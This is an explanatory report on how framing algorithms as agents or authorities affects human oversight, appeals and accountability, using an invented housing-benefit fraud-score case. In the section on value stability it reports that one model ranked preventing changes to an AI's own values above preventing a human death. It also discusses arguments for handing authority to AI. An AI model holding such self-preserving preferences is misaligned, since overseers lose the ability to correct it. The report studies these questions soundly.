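# How attributing agency or values to algorithms affects human oversight of automated decisions

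## What does it mean to treat an algorithm as an agent, and what is oversight for?

Welfare departments, banks, employers and hospitals use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a loan, a job or a treatment. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or materially shapes, whether or not a human signs it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the software, and the affected person is the person the decision is about. Many deployers also appoint a reviewer to check, approve or reconsider the software's output.

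People who work with such systems often talk about them as if they were colleagues. They say "the algorithm flagged her," "the system wants another document," or "the model doesn't trust new addresses." Critics worry that this way of talking, along with the systems' appearance and official status, makes automated decisions harder to check, overrule or appeal. Others suspect that it makes them easier to challenge, or has little effect.

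### A suspended payment

In an invented case, a woman receives a monthly housing benefit. Her welfare department runs a fraud model, a statistical program that computes a score between 0 and 1 from facts in a claimant's record. Her score is 0.27. Managers have set a cut-off of 0.25, and every claim above it goes to a caseworker with a suggestion to suspend payment. The caseworker approves the suggestion. A few days later, the department writes to her: "The system has determined that your claim does not meet the conditions for payment."

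If the score is a well-calibrated probability, about 27 of every 100 claimants who score 0.27 have committed fraud and 73 have not, so the woman is more likely innocent than guilty. Suspending her payment may still be a defensible policy, since the department might think a short suspension does less harm than undetected fraud. But somebody at the department adopted that policy, and with a cut-off of 0.30 she would have been paid.

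Between the design of the model and the end of an appeal, quite a few people can change something, though seldom the same thing.

| Step | Who acts | What they can change | What they cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The developers | What counts as "fraud" in the training examples; which facts about a claimant the model uses | The outcome of any single claim |
| Data | Investigators and records staff | The entries themselves, such as a wrong address or an honest mistake filed as fraud | The weight the model gives to an entry |
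| Deployment | Managers at the department | Whether to use the model at all; the cut-off; the caseworkers' time per claim; the wording of the letter | The model's inner workings, unless the contract allows it |
| Output | Nobody | Nothing: the software computes 0.27 from the record | |
| Review | The caseworker | Whether this payment stops, and whether to ask for documents first | The cut-off, the model, the length of the queue |
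| Appeal | The claimant, then a tribunal | This one decision | Other claimants' suspensions, and usually the cut-off |

The letter attributes the decision to "the system", the one row of the table where no one chooses anything. People make the choices in the rows above and below it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "the AI decided" hides human decisions about design, procurement and configuration, spreads responsibility thinly among developers, deployers and operators, and so risks weakening oversight. Their argument is about what the phrase could do, and experiments are needed to find out whether caseworkers or claimants actually behave differently after reading it.

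### Four versions of the letter

The department could have written much more plainly: "We have suspended your payment. Our software estimated a 27 per cent chance of fraud, we review every claim above 25 per cent, and one of our caseworkers approved the suspension." Every change from that wording invites the reader to attribute something to the software.

The phrase "the system has determined" encourages readers to attribute agency to the system, which means treating it as something that acts, decides or intends, whether or not it does. Names, job titles and first-person speech tend to have the same effect, and presenting a system through such cues is agent framing. A department can frame a system as an agent without readers attributing agency to it, and readers can also attribute agency without any framing, as many people do when they shout at a printer.

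Suppose the department had written, "The system puts the protection of public money first and could not accept your claim." This wording invites readers to attribute values to the system, meaning to treat it as having preferences, priorities or moral commitments of its own. The priority belongs to the managers who chose 0.25 over 0.30, but the wording assigns it to the software, which makes it hard for the claimant to dispute.

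A third version has a bordered box instead of sentences: "Fraud indicator 0.27. Status: suspended. Ref. 4471-B." This changes the system's materiality, the physical or documentary form in which people meet it. A robot at a service desk, a traffic-light colour on the caseworker's screen and a figure in a file could all convey the same 0.27. Unlike the other three concepts, materiality is a feature of the encounter rather than a belief about the system, but it belongs with them because form shapes what people believe. Here, the box gives no sign of anyone behind it, and a bare number with a reference code looks like a measurement.

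The final version is "The national fraud detection system, which government specialists certified, has confirmed a risk in your claim." This adds apparent authority, which is the standing an output seems to have because of presumed expertise, official status or institutional backing.

Agency and authority are distinct, though much of the literature conflates them. People trust a thermometer's reading without thinking of it as an agent, and they recognize a toddler as an agent without deferring to the toddler's judgment. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to argue that seeing a system as a thinking thing is "a vehicle, not a driver" of deference. It makes the system something to which one could hand a judgment, but people actually do so because they believe the system knows better than they do. Humans undoubtedly think,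 for example, yet there are many humans one wouldn't ask to calculate a dosage. The paper is conceptual and tests none of this on reviewers, but its argument matters for experiments that do. If an experimenter gives a system both a human name and an expert title, and people then defer to it, the result doesn't show which of the two caused the deference.

The same paper borrows a distinction from the philosophy of expertise that fits the caseworker well. He can treat the 0.27 as one more piece of evidence, alongside the tenancy agreement and the bank statements, or he can let it replace his own weighing of the evidence. He defers in the strong sense only in the second case, but an observer would see the same approval and signature in both.

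### Why people see a mind in a score

In psychology, anthropomorphism is the tendency to credit nonhuman things with humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that it varies with three things: how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind, how much a person wants to explain and predict the thing, and how much they want company. The wish to explain and predict matters most for a fraud model. In five studies reported in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010), people credited a nonhuman thing with more of a mind when it seemed less predictable or when they were paid to predict it accurately. In a sixth, people who anthropomorphised a thing found it easier to understand and predict. These studies did not involve caseworkers, but if their findings carry over, a caseworker who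 cannot see why one claim scored 0.27 and a near-identical one 0.19 could easily think "it doesn't like her", and would then feel that he understood the score better than he does.

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey asked which of the two was more capable of one thing, such as feeling pain or planning, or asked for a personal judgment about them. The ratings of mental capacities fell along two dimensions, which the psychologists named experience and agency. Experience includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency covers self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. This use of "agency" is wider than deciding and acting, though it includes the capacities that deciding seems to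 need. People saw God as high in agency and low in experience.

Agency and experience correlated with different moral judgments. How much people thought a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. How painful they thought it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. So a person who sees the fraud model as able to plan and decide, but not to feel, may already see it as something that can be blamed.

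Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, consider it premature to conclude that people divide mental life into two parts. They argue that the two-way split may capture how people tell different kinds of beings apart rather than how they think about minds. This criticism seems fair, since the original analysis used the average ratings of just 13 very different characters. For this report, it is enough that someone can credit a system with thinking while denying that it feels anything, and that attributing thought may have different effects from attributing feeling.

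Talking about a machine as if it had a mind is not always a mistake. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance involves using its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance involves ignoring the physics and assuming that the thing will work as its makers designed it to, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. The intentional stance involves treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's example, we might predict that a chess computer won't take our knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook, and it doesn't want that. Freire and colleagues present the intentional stance as a practical device that doesn't require any view of what the machine is really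 like. Dennett went further in 1981 and held that any system whose behaviour can be predicted well with this strategy is a believer in the fullest sense.

Suppose the caseworker has noticed that the model "distrusts" people who move house a lot. This may be an excellent rule of thumb for guessing the next score. But his job is to judge whether this score is right about this woman. For that he needs design-stance knowledge, namely that the model adds to the score for each change of address, and that one of the changes in her record never happened. Intentional talk becomes a problem for oversight when it feels like an answer and he stops looking before he learns these facts.

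### Oversight, contestability and accountability

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor a system and can correct, overrule or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller working definition, developed from a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as monitoring and intervening by people whom an organisation has deliberately assigned and trained, with the work often spread across several people and levels. The paper judges effectiveness by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. By that standard, a conscientious caseworker who opens every file but never prevents a wrongful suspension has not provided effective oversight.

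They also distinguish layers of oversight that work at different speeds. In the benefit case, the caseworker works on single claims in real time. An analyst works at what they term the systemic layer, and might notice after three months that the model flags one housing estate at four times the usual rate and get it retrained. A compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out related terms that are common in policy documents. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The caseworker is in the loop. If the department suspended payments automatically and had a supervisor review unusual cases, the supervisor would be on the loop. A person can hold either position without being able to do anything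 useful. Courts and legislatures have their own tests for how much a human must do before the involvement counts.

Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the power to intervene. Suppose the caseworker is formally free to decline every suggestion, but he has ninety seconds per claim, cannot open the address history, and must write a justification only when he declines. Gaube and colleagues call the result of such arrangements an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

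Contestability means that an affected person, here the claimant, can in practice challenge a decision and have it changed. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) studied 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submitters agreed that contestability exists to protect individuals, disagreed about what it is, and mostly pictured it working as it does for human decisions. The paper treats contestability as broader than recourse or appeal. Recourse, in the narrow technical sense, means that a person can alter the outcome by changing the facts that go into the model, for example by staying at one address for a year so that the score drops to 0.19. It assumes that the decision was right. An appeal, as some of the literature uses the word, corrects a decision based on faulty data, such as the house move that never happened. Contestability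 also requires ways for people to object if they choose to, and a process for reviewing their objections. The Australian principle covered the use of an algorithm as well as its output, so a claimant might also ask why the department runs a fraud model on housing benefit at all.

Mundane obstacles often stop people from challenging decisions. Lyons and colleagues cite findings from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, that some US state governments failed to notify people that a decision had been made, explained it inadequately, or left out how to appeal. People can still go to court in such cases if they have the money and time and know their rights. A letter could fail in all these ways even if it described the algorithm purely as a tool.

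Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Oversight, contestability and accountability don't always occur together. A department's caseworkers might check each suspension carefully while its letters mention no way to appeal, which is oversight without contestability. Another department might stop payments automatically, with nobody watching, while a tribunal quickly restores them for anyone who complains. This is contestability without oversight, and it does little for people who don't complain. In a third department, there might be accountability without either: a minister answers to parliament for every wrongful suspension and pays compensation from the department's budget years later, but no caseworker could have stopped the suspensions and no claimant could have challenged them at the time. There may also be oversight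 without accountability, if a pool of anonymous reviewers has full power to overrule the model but no one in particular has to explain why they didn't.

### How an attribution could do harm

Treating the model as an agent, or as an authority, could let a wrongful suspension through in two ways. The caseworker might check less because he assumes the system has already considered the matter, or the claimant might object less because she thinks a machine has looked at everything and there is nobody to persuade. Researchers have studied the caseworker's side far more. It overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the system fails to flag. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) disputes this emphasis. It accepts that reviewers over-rely on systems, but argues that the central question in consequential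 decisions is whether the person subject to the decision keeps any ability to understand, question and reshape it.

A little arithmetic shows why both matter. Take the suspensions that the model wrongly suggests. Let *c* be the share that caseworkers catch, *a* the share of the remaining claimants who appeal, and *w* the share of those appeals that succeed. The share of wrongful suspensions that stand is then

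(1 − *c*) × (1 − *a* × *w*).

With made-up values of *c* = 0.40, *a* = 0.25 and *w* = 0.80, 480 of every 1,000 wrongful suggestions end as lasting suspensions. If agent framing lowers the caseworkers' catch rate to 0.30, the figure rises to 560. If it lowers only the appeal rate, to 0.15, the figure is 528. If it does both, the figure is 616. A study of caseworkers alone would miss the increase that comes from fewer appeals. The formula could also understate the harm, because a department that hears few complaints may conclude that its model is accurate. If the department also files unchallenged suspensions as confirmed fraud, they can become training examples for the next version.

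The two effects also depend on different texts, because the claimant reads the letter and the caseworker reads a screen. The phrase "the system has determined" can therefore affect how the caseworker checks the decision only if similar wording appears on the screen.

A plausible rival hypothesis is that seeing an algorithm as an agent makes people more suspicious of it. Agents have motives and can be biased, careless or wrong, and people normally ask them for reasons, which they rarely do with an instrument like a thermometer. On this view, "the system has determined" gives the woman something to disagree with, while a box showing only 0.27 looks like a fact about her. Some psychological background comes from *feeling robots and human zombies*, in which Gray and Wegner suggest that a human-looking robot may unsettle people because it seems to have a mind. But unease doesn't necessarily lead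 to scrutiny, since a person can find a machine creepy and still obey it.

The study that comes closest to directly comparing these ideas gives some support to each. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 American adults rated ChatGPT's mental capacities and, in a separate task, answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could switch. The choices actually came from earlier human participants, who were right about 62 per cent of the time. When the advice conflicted with their own answer, people switched in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy barely changed. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT, such as memory, knowledge and reasoning, took its advice more often,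 while those who attributed more feeling to it took its advice somewhat less often.

So the worry about deference and the rival hypothesis may both be right, but about different attributions. People would check a fraud model less if they saw it as clever and more if they saw it as moody. However, the study is correlational and did not change how participants saw ChatGPT, so people inclined to take advice may also be inclined to rate the adviser as clever. The stakes were also low, since the task involved country populations rather than anyone's rent money.

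It is also possible that wording has very little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States seven or eight pages of articles about AI, with or without humanlike language, and asked for their views before and after. One version described recommender systems as "smart engines" that make predictions, while its counterpart described companies using algorithms to make predictions. The final sample of 815 people included a group that read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. When the researchers pooled the results for the two technologies they studied, the evidence on twelve of thirteen measures favoured no meaningful difference between the wordings, and the thirteenth was inconclusive. The measures included how people ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility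 for a harm.

That is decent evidence against large, immediate effects of wording on general opinion, but it is weaker evidence about responsibility than it seems. The researchers included the catastrophe articles to show that a single reading could shift people's views. Those articles did shift views on AI's effect on society and on safety testing, but they barely changed the responsibility rankings of users and of developers and deployers, so those rankings may be hard to move with any text. The participants were also all reading about AI in general, rather than working through a queue of claims or reading a letter about their own rent.

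## Does an algorithm have aims or values of its own?

When a caseworker says that the fraud model "wants to protect public money", he could mean at least three things. He may mean that its makers valued public money and designed the model to protect it. He may mean that the model behaves as if it had that goal, so thinking of it this way helps him predict the next score. Or he may mean that the model itself holds the value and could answer for it by giving the reasons it acted on, considering objections, and changing course if an objection is good.

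These claims have different consequences for a suspended claimant. If the makers' choices explain her suspension, she can ask the makers to defend them. If the model only behaves as if it had a goal, knowing this may help her predict its next score, but it doesn't tell her whom to ask about the suspension. Arguing with the model would make sense only if it could answer for its values.

### The ratio behind the cut-off

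Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful suspension, *M* the cost of a missed fraud, and *p* the probability that a claimant has committed fraud. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Suspending her then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and paying her has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Suspension is the cheaper option when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. For the woman who scored 0.27, it settles everything:

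| A missed fraud counts as | Cut-off | Outcome at 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wrongful suspension | 0.50 | Paid |
| 2.3 wrongful suspensions | 0.30 | Paid |
| 3 wrongful suspensions | 0.25 | Suspended |
| 4 wrongful suspensions | 0.20 | Suspended |

Among 100 claimants with her score, suspending everyone harms 73 innocent people, and paying everyone misses 27 frauds. If the two errors are equally bad, paying everyone is better. If a missed fraud is four times as bad as a wrongful suspension, the 27 frauds are as bad as 108 wrongful suspensions, so suspending everyone is better.

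The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio of harms that a cut-off implies. The managers' cut-off of 0.25 implies that a missed fraud is three times as bad as a wrongful suspension, whether or not anyone at the department thought about it that way. The model's apparent distrust of this woman is therefore a ratio that somebody chose, and she or a tribunal can ask that person to defend it.

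The ratio also depends on other choices. A single cut-off treats *W* as the same for everyone, although losing a month's rent is much worse for someone without savings. If the harm to her is twice the usual amount, the department's own valuation of fraud gives a cut-off of 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40, and she gets her money. The formula also assumes that the score is the probability of fraud. If a third of the cases investigators filed as fraud were honest mistakes, spread evenly across the scores, her probability of fraud would be 0.18, below every cut-off in the table.

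### The case for calling systems agents

People can still talk about the model's goals when that helps them predict its scores, which is the purpose of Dennett's intentional stance. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, but whose objectives and constraints come from human design and use. The term lets people describe a system as if it had goals without implying that it has human-like intentions or moral responsibility.

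Actor-network theory, which the sociologists Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law founded in the 1980s, goes further. As Fritz, Brandt and colleagues explain in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, it treats humans and non-humans alike when describing how something comes about. In Latour's examples, people adjust their pace to an automatic door-closer, and a hotel guest hands in the room key because it is attached to a heavy weight. In the benefits office, the length of the queue and the form that demands a justification only for declining a suggestion both shape what the caseworker does. An account of his intentions alone would leave out most of what influenced him, so the theory gives anyone investigating a bad decision good reason to examine the whole arrangement. Latour also concludes that responsibility must be shared among everything involved, which is harder to accept, because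 a queue can't explain a decision or compensate anyone for it.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) count a system as an agent, whether or not it has a mind, if it changes state in response to a stimulus, can also change state without one, and can change the rules that govern those changes. Whether a system qualifies depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold defined on those features, and evil if any action violates it. They treat responsibility separately, so a moral agent in their sense may not be responsible for its actions.

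The department's engineers would probably say that the fraud model fails this test, because it computes a score when a record comes in and its rules change only when somebody retrains it. The claimant sees much less. To her, letters arrive unprompted and the criteria seem to shift from year to year, so the same software may well pass. This is awkward, because a department could then make its model more of an agent by telling people less about it. Floridi and Sanders could reply that whether something is an agent always depended on how it is described, and that an honest observer says which description they are using.

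Their approach does have practical appeal, because the department can act without first proving that anybody meant harm. If the threshold were five wrongful suspensions per thousand claims, the department could modify, disconnect or delete the model once it exceeded that rate.

### The case against

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts from the standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent's beliefs, desires and "intending to act" form an internal state. That state causes outward behavior that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson grants that computers can meet every condition except the one about the internal state. Two people with a gun within reach might have identical beliefs and desires about a third person, yet only one shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to the intending to act, which comes from human freedom and which computers lack.

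Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, and readers who think human choices have ordinary causes may not be persuaded. But much of the paper doesn't depend on it. Johnson argues that a designer, an artefact and a user are all at work whenever a computer does something. When a landmine kills a child years after a war, nobody is operating it, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it intended that death. Their intentions still explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson applies the same reasoning to programs that learn. If the designer and user can't foresee what such a program will do, they took a risk, but that doesn't make the program a separate party. Johnson also thinks the artefact isn't neutral, because people built it to respond in particular ways.

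Véliz (2021) compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but feel nothing. Véliz argues that something that can't feel can't value anything, so an algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, possibly with numerical weights. This fairly describes *W* and *M*. The argument settles less about responsibility in general because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, philosophers disagree about whether responsibility requires free will and whether only humans can have it.

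Fritz and colleagues object to describing algorithms as agents. They point out that avalanches and rabid dogs also hurt people, yet nobody calls them moral agents, and that engineers can reprogram or switch off a faulty system without calling it a moral agent. They also warn that Floridi's approach, by setting human intention aside, prevents an observer from asking who was responsible and may excuse those people too early. They list eight candidates for responsibility when a machine-learning system does harm, from the developers of the general-purpose algorithm to the user who must work with it, and the system itself is only one of them. They even fault Johnson, whose later work distinguishes the causal agency of things from the intentional agency of people, for using the word "agency" for both.

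People design the software and write the rules for its use. So even if machines could be moral agents, people would still have to decide whether a welfare department should build its software to be one or treat it as one.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "agent." Floridi and Sanders, Johnson, and Fritz and colleagues all accept that software has morally important effects, and none of them holds the software responsible. They differ over whether calling software an agent helps people notice those effects or makes it easier for the humans behind the software to avoid questions. This question is partly empirical, so conceptual analysis alone can't settle it.

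### Models trained on written values

The fraud model is an easy case because it can't give reasons for its scores. Language models are harder. Some developers write down the values they want a model to show and train it accordingly, and the model can then state priorities, give reasons and respond to objections. Suppose the department replaces its score with a language model that reads each file and writes, "I recommend suspension because the risk to public funds outweighs the hardship." This answers the question about *W* and *M* only if the model would weigh the risk and the hardship in the same way in the next file.

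An influential experiment by Mazeika and colleagues in 2025 suggested that models do have stable values. As Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) describe it in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, it collected the choices of 23 models between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as saving lives or receiving money, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In the kind of statistical model it used, an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ with a spread σ. The probability of choosing A over B is then

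Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The choices fitted this pattern well, especially in larger models, and the fit survived translation and rewording. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether those values also hold when the task changes. They gave five models choices among 50 outcomes, either with no context or while the model was working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking changed little, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the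 lowest. When working on a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values or code above preventing a human death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when working on a news article.

Welfare decisions depend on the kind of ratio that changed between contexts in the experiment. Suppose a model implicitly weights a missed fraud three times as heavily as a wrongful suspension in one context, and that ratio falls by a factor of 2.47 in another. The probability of fraud at which it recommends suspension then rises from 25 to about 45 per cent, so a claimant with a 27 per cent chance of fraud would be paid instead of suspended. This example is hypothetical, as the experiment included no benefit decisions. Trhlik and colleagues also didn't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.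 People write differently in a school essay than in a video script, and we don't usually conclude that they have no values. Whether the model's preferences or its guess changed, a reviewer has the same problem predicting its next recommendation.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that models' value-guided decisions were highly stable when the prompt was reworded, but their descriptions of their own values were less stable. Trhlik and colleagues similarly found that paraphrasing mattered much less than changing the task. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points across eight framings, while others' barely changed. A deployer therefore can't judge its own model's stability from another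 model's.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a different test, based on the principle that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They turned each of 100 statements from the earlier experiment into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most choiceworthy. Models chose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a given ladder and fixed statement if its rate of choosing the ladder's version never fell from one step to the next.

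On average, the 16 model configurations passed about 59 per cent of the time. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, passed 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers had models compare two versions from the same ladder directly, the models' choices matched the intended order 97 per cent of the time. The models could therefore generally identify the better version, but their choices didn't consistently reflect that ranking when the versions were compared with a third option. In the GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model with reasoning on passed more often than the largest with it off. This is evidence against the idea that larger models are automatically more coherent.

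Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is strict, because one small dip fails a whole ladder. The models' choices mostly trended in the right direction, but small reversals can matter a great deal to the people affected. A claimant facing eviction in two weeks might get a worse recommendation than one facing it in two months, even though the same model would rate the first hardship as greater if prompted to compare them. Consistency also varied widely by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89 per cent of the time on life and species, and 39 per cent on personal freedom.

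Together, these experiments support the claim that language models behave as if they had values, at least broadly. They don't show that a model could be held accountable for a particular trade-off. A model may produce a good justification for suspending one claimant's payments and an equally good one for paying the next, and someone who read only one of them wouldn't notice the conflict.

Some people may follow the advice anyway. In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, but the questions were about population sizes, which anyone can look up. Caseworkers have no such way to check whether public money outweighs a particular hardship, so those who defer too much on moral questions are less likely to find out that they do.

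### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to systems much more capable than they are. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. By this account, the reasoning was roughly that if an AI system has proved better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, which they said people should let drive once statistics show that they are safer.

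Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had earlier argued that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke up for human agency. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

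Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also said that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting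 humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his previous remarks on the topic.

The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but a benefit decision involves both. It requires estimating the chance of fraud from a record, which is a task, and deciding how many innocent people may lose their rent money to stop one fraud, which is governing on a small scale. A language model that reads the file and recommends suspension does both at once, without anyone having to write down how many wrongful suspensions are acceptable for each fraud stopped.

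This also limits the comparison with self-driving cars. People broadly agree that fewer deaths on the road are better, so crash statistics can show which driver is safer. In the benefit case, suppose one system makes 100 wrongful suspensions and misses 20 frauds, while another makes 40 wrongful suspensions and misses 50 frauds. If the errors are equally bad, the second system is better, with a total of 90 against 120. If a missed fraud is four times as bad as a wrongful suspension, the first is better, with a weighted total of 180 against 240. Statistics can't show that an AI system decides better until somebody has chosen how much weight to give each kind of error.

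### Would good values reduce the need for oversight?

If the public did settle the ratio and a model applied it faithfully, there would be a serious argument for less human review, because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose a reviewer catches 40 per cent of wrong recommendations but also reverses 5 per cent of right ones. If the model is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 80 errors and adds 40. If it is wrong in only 50, the reviewer fixes 20 and adds about 48. If all errors count equally, review does more harm than good once the model's error rate falls below about 11 per cent. Requiring a reviewer's signature in every case doesn't answer this argument for handing decisions to well-behaved systems.

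However, good values wouldn't prevent every kind of error. A model that cared about fairness would still suspend the woman if her record contained a house move that never happened. So could a kind and conscientious caseworker, and we don't treat his kindness as a reason to abolish appeals. Amodei's comparison with autocracy also applies here, since people may want a say in how the state treats them even when it treats them well.

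The argument also depends on knowing the model's error rate. Ajayi and colleagues argue that trusting an autonomous system requires confidence that its values are both reasonable and coherent, since otherwise people can infer little about its choice in one case from its choice in another. People have to examine the system's decisions to gain that confidence. The model's account of its values can't provide it, and neither can the developer's written statement of them, which records what the developer was aiming for.

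The department needn't check every case. If people who haven't seen the model's recommendations decide 300 randomly chosen cases, and the model is wrong in none of them, its error rate is probably below 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about one time in twenty. The department could then reasonably review fewer individual cases, as long as it kept sampling and left appeals open. But Trhlik and colleagues found that preferences shift considerably between tasks, so an error-free sample of housing benefit cases wouldn't establish much about disability claims. The department would have to sample again whenever it gave the model new work.

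## Do people check a system's work less when it is presented as an agent?

A welfare department could introduce its fraud model to caseworkers as "the screening software" or as "Casey, our digital fraud officer". The scores would be the same under either name. If presenting a model as an agent weakens human oversight, caseworkers who know it as Casey should catch fewer of its mistakes.

Much of the research on humanlike AI measures how much people say they trust a system, rather than how much they check its work. Someone can trust a system and still check its work, or distrust it but approve everything because the queue is long. In the most useful experiments, researchers give people flawed work and count how many flaws they find.

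### One set of documents, three authors

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that closely resembles the caseworker's situation. They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23 per cent of whom said that their organisation lists AI agents (software that takes on tasks or roles) on its organisation or workflow charts. One example is "Heath Ledger", an agent that processes a firm's invoices. It has a job title and gets monthly performance reviews, but a human manager must still approve each payment.

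About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check and analysed the other 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The HR managers got job descriptions and the finance managers got budgets.

Within each field, all the managers saw the same documents, but the introduction attributed them to one of three authors. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart. A third group read the same description of Alex, a human employee.

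The researchers scored the reviews with a measure called F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager flagged. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of which are real errors, recall is 8/20, or 0.40, precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and F1 is 0.50. A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall but very low precision, and therefore a low F1.

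Managers could also ask for another reviewer, and nearly all did when no reward tickets were at stake. The researchers then changed the rules so that managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

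| Outcome | All managers, AI tool | Change with AI employee | Managers with AI on the chart, AI tool | Change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | Almost none | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Recall | 0.41 | Almost none | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another reviewer, with stakes | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility given to oneself | 59 of 100 | −1 or −2 | 51 of 100 | −9 |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 14 of 100 | +3 | 19 of 100 | +8 |

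Across all managers, none of these changes is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The estimated effect on F1 is −0.003 (standard error 0.019), with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.04 to 0.03. This is reasonable evidence against a large average effect, at least for a single session.

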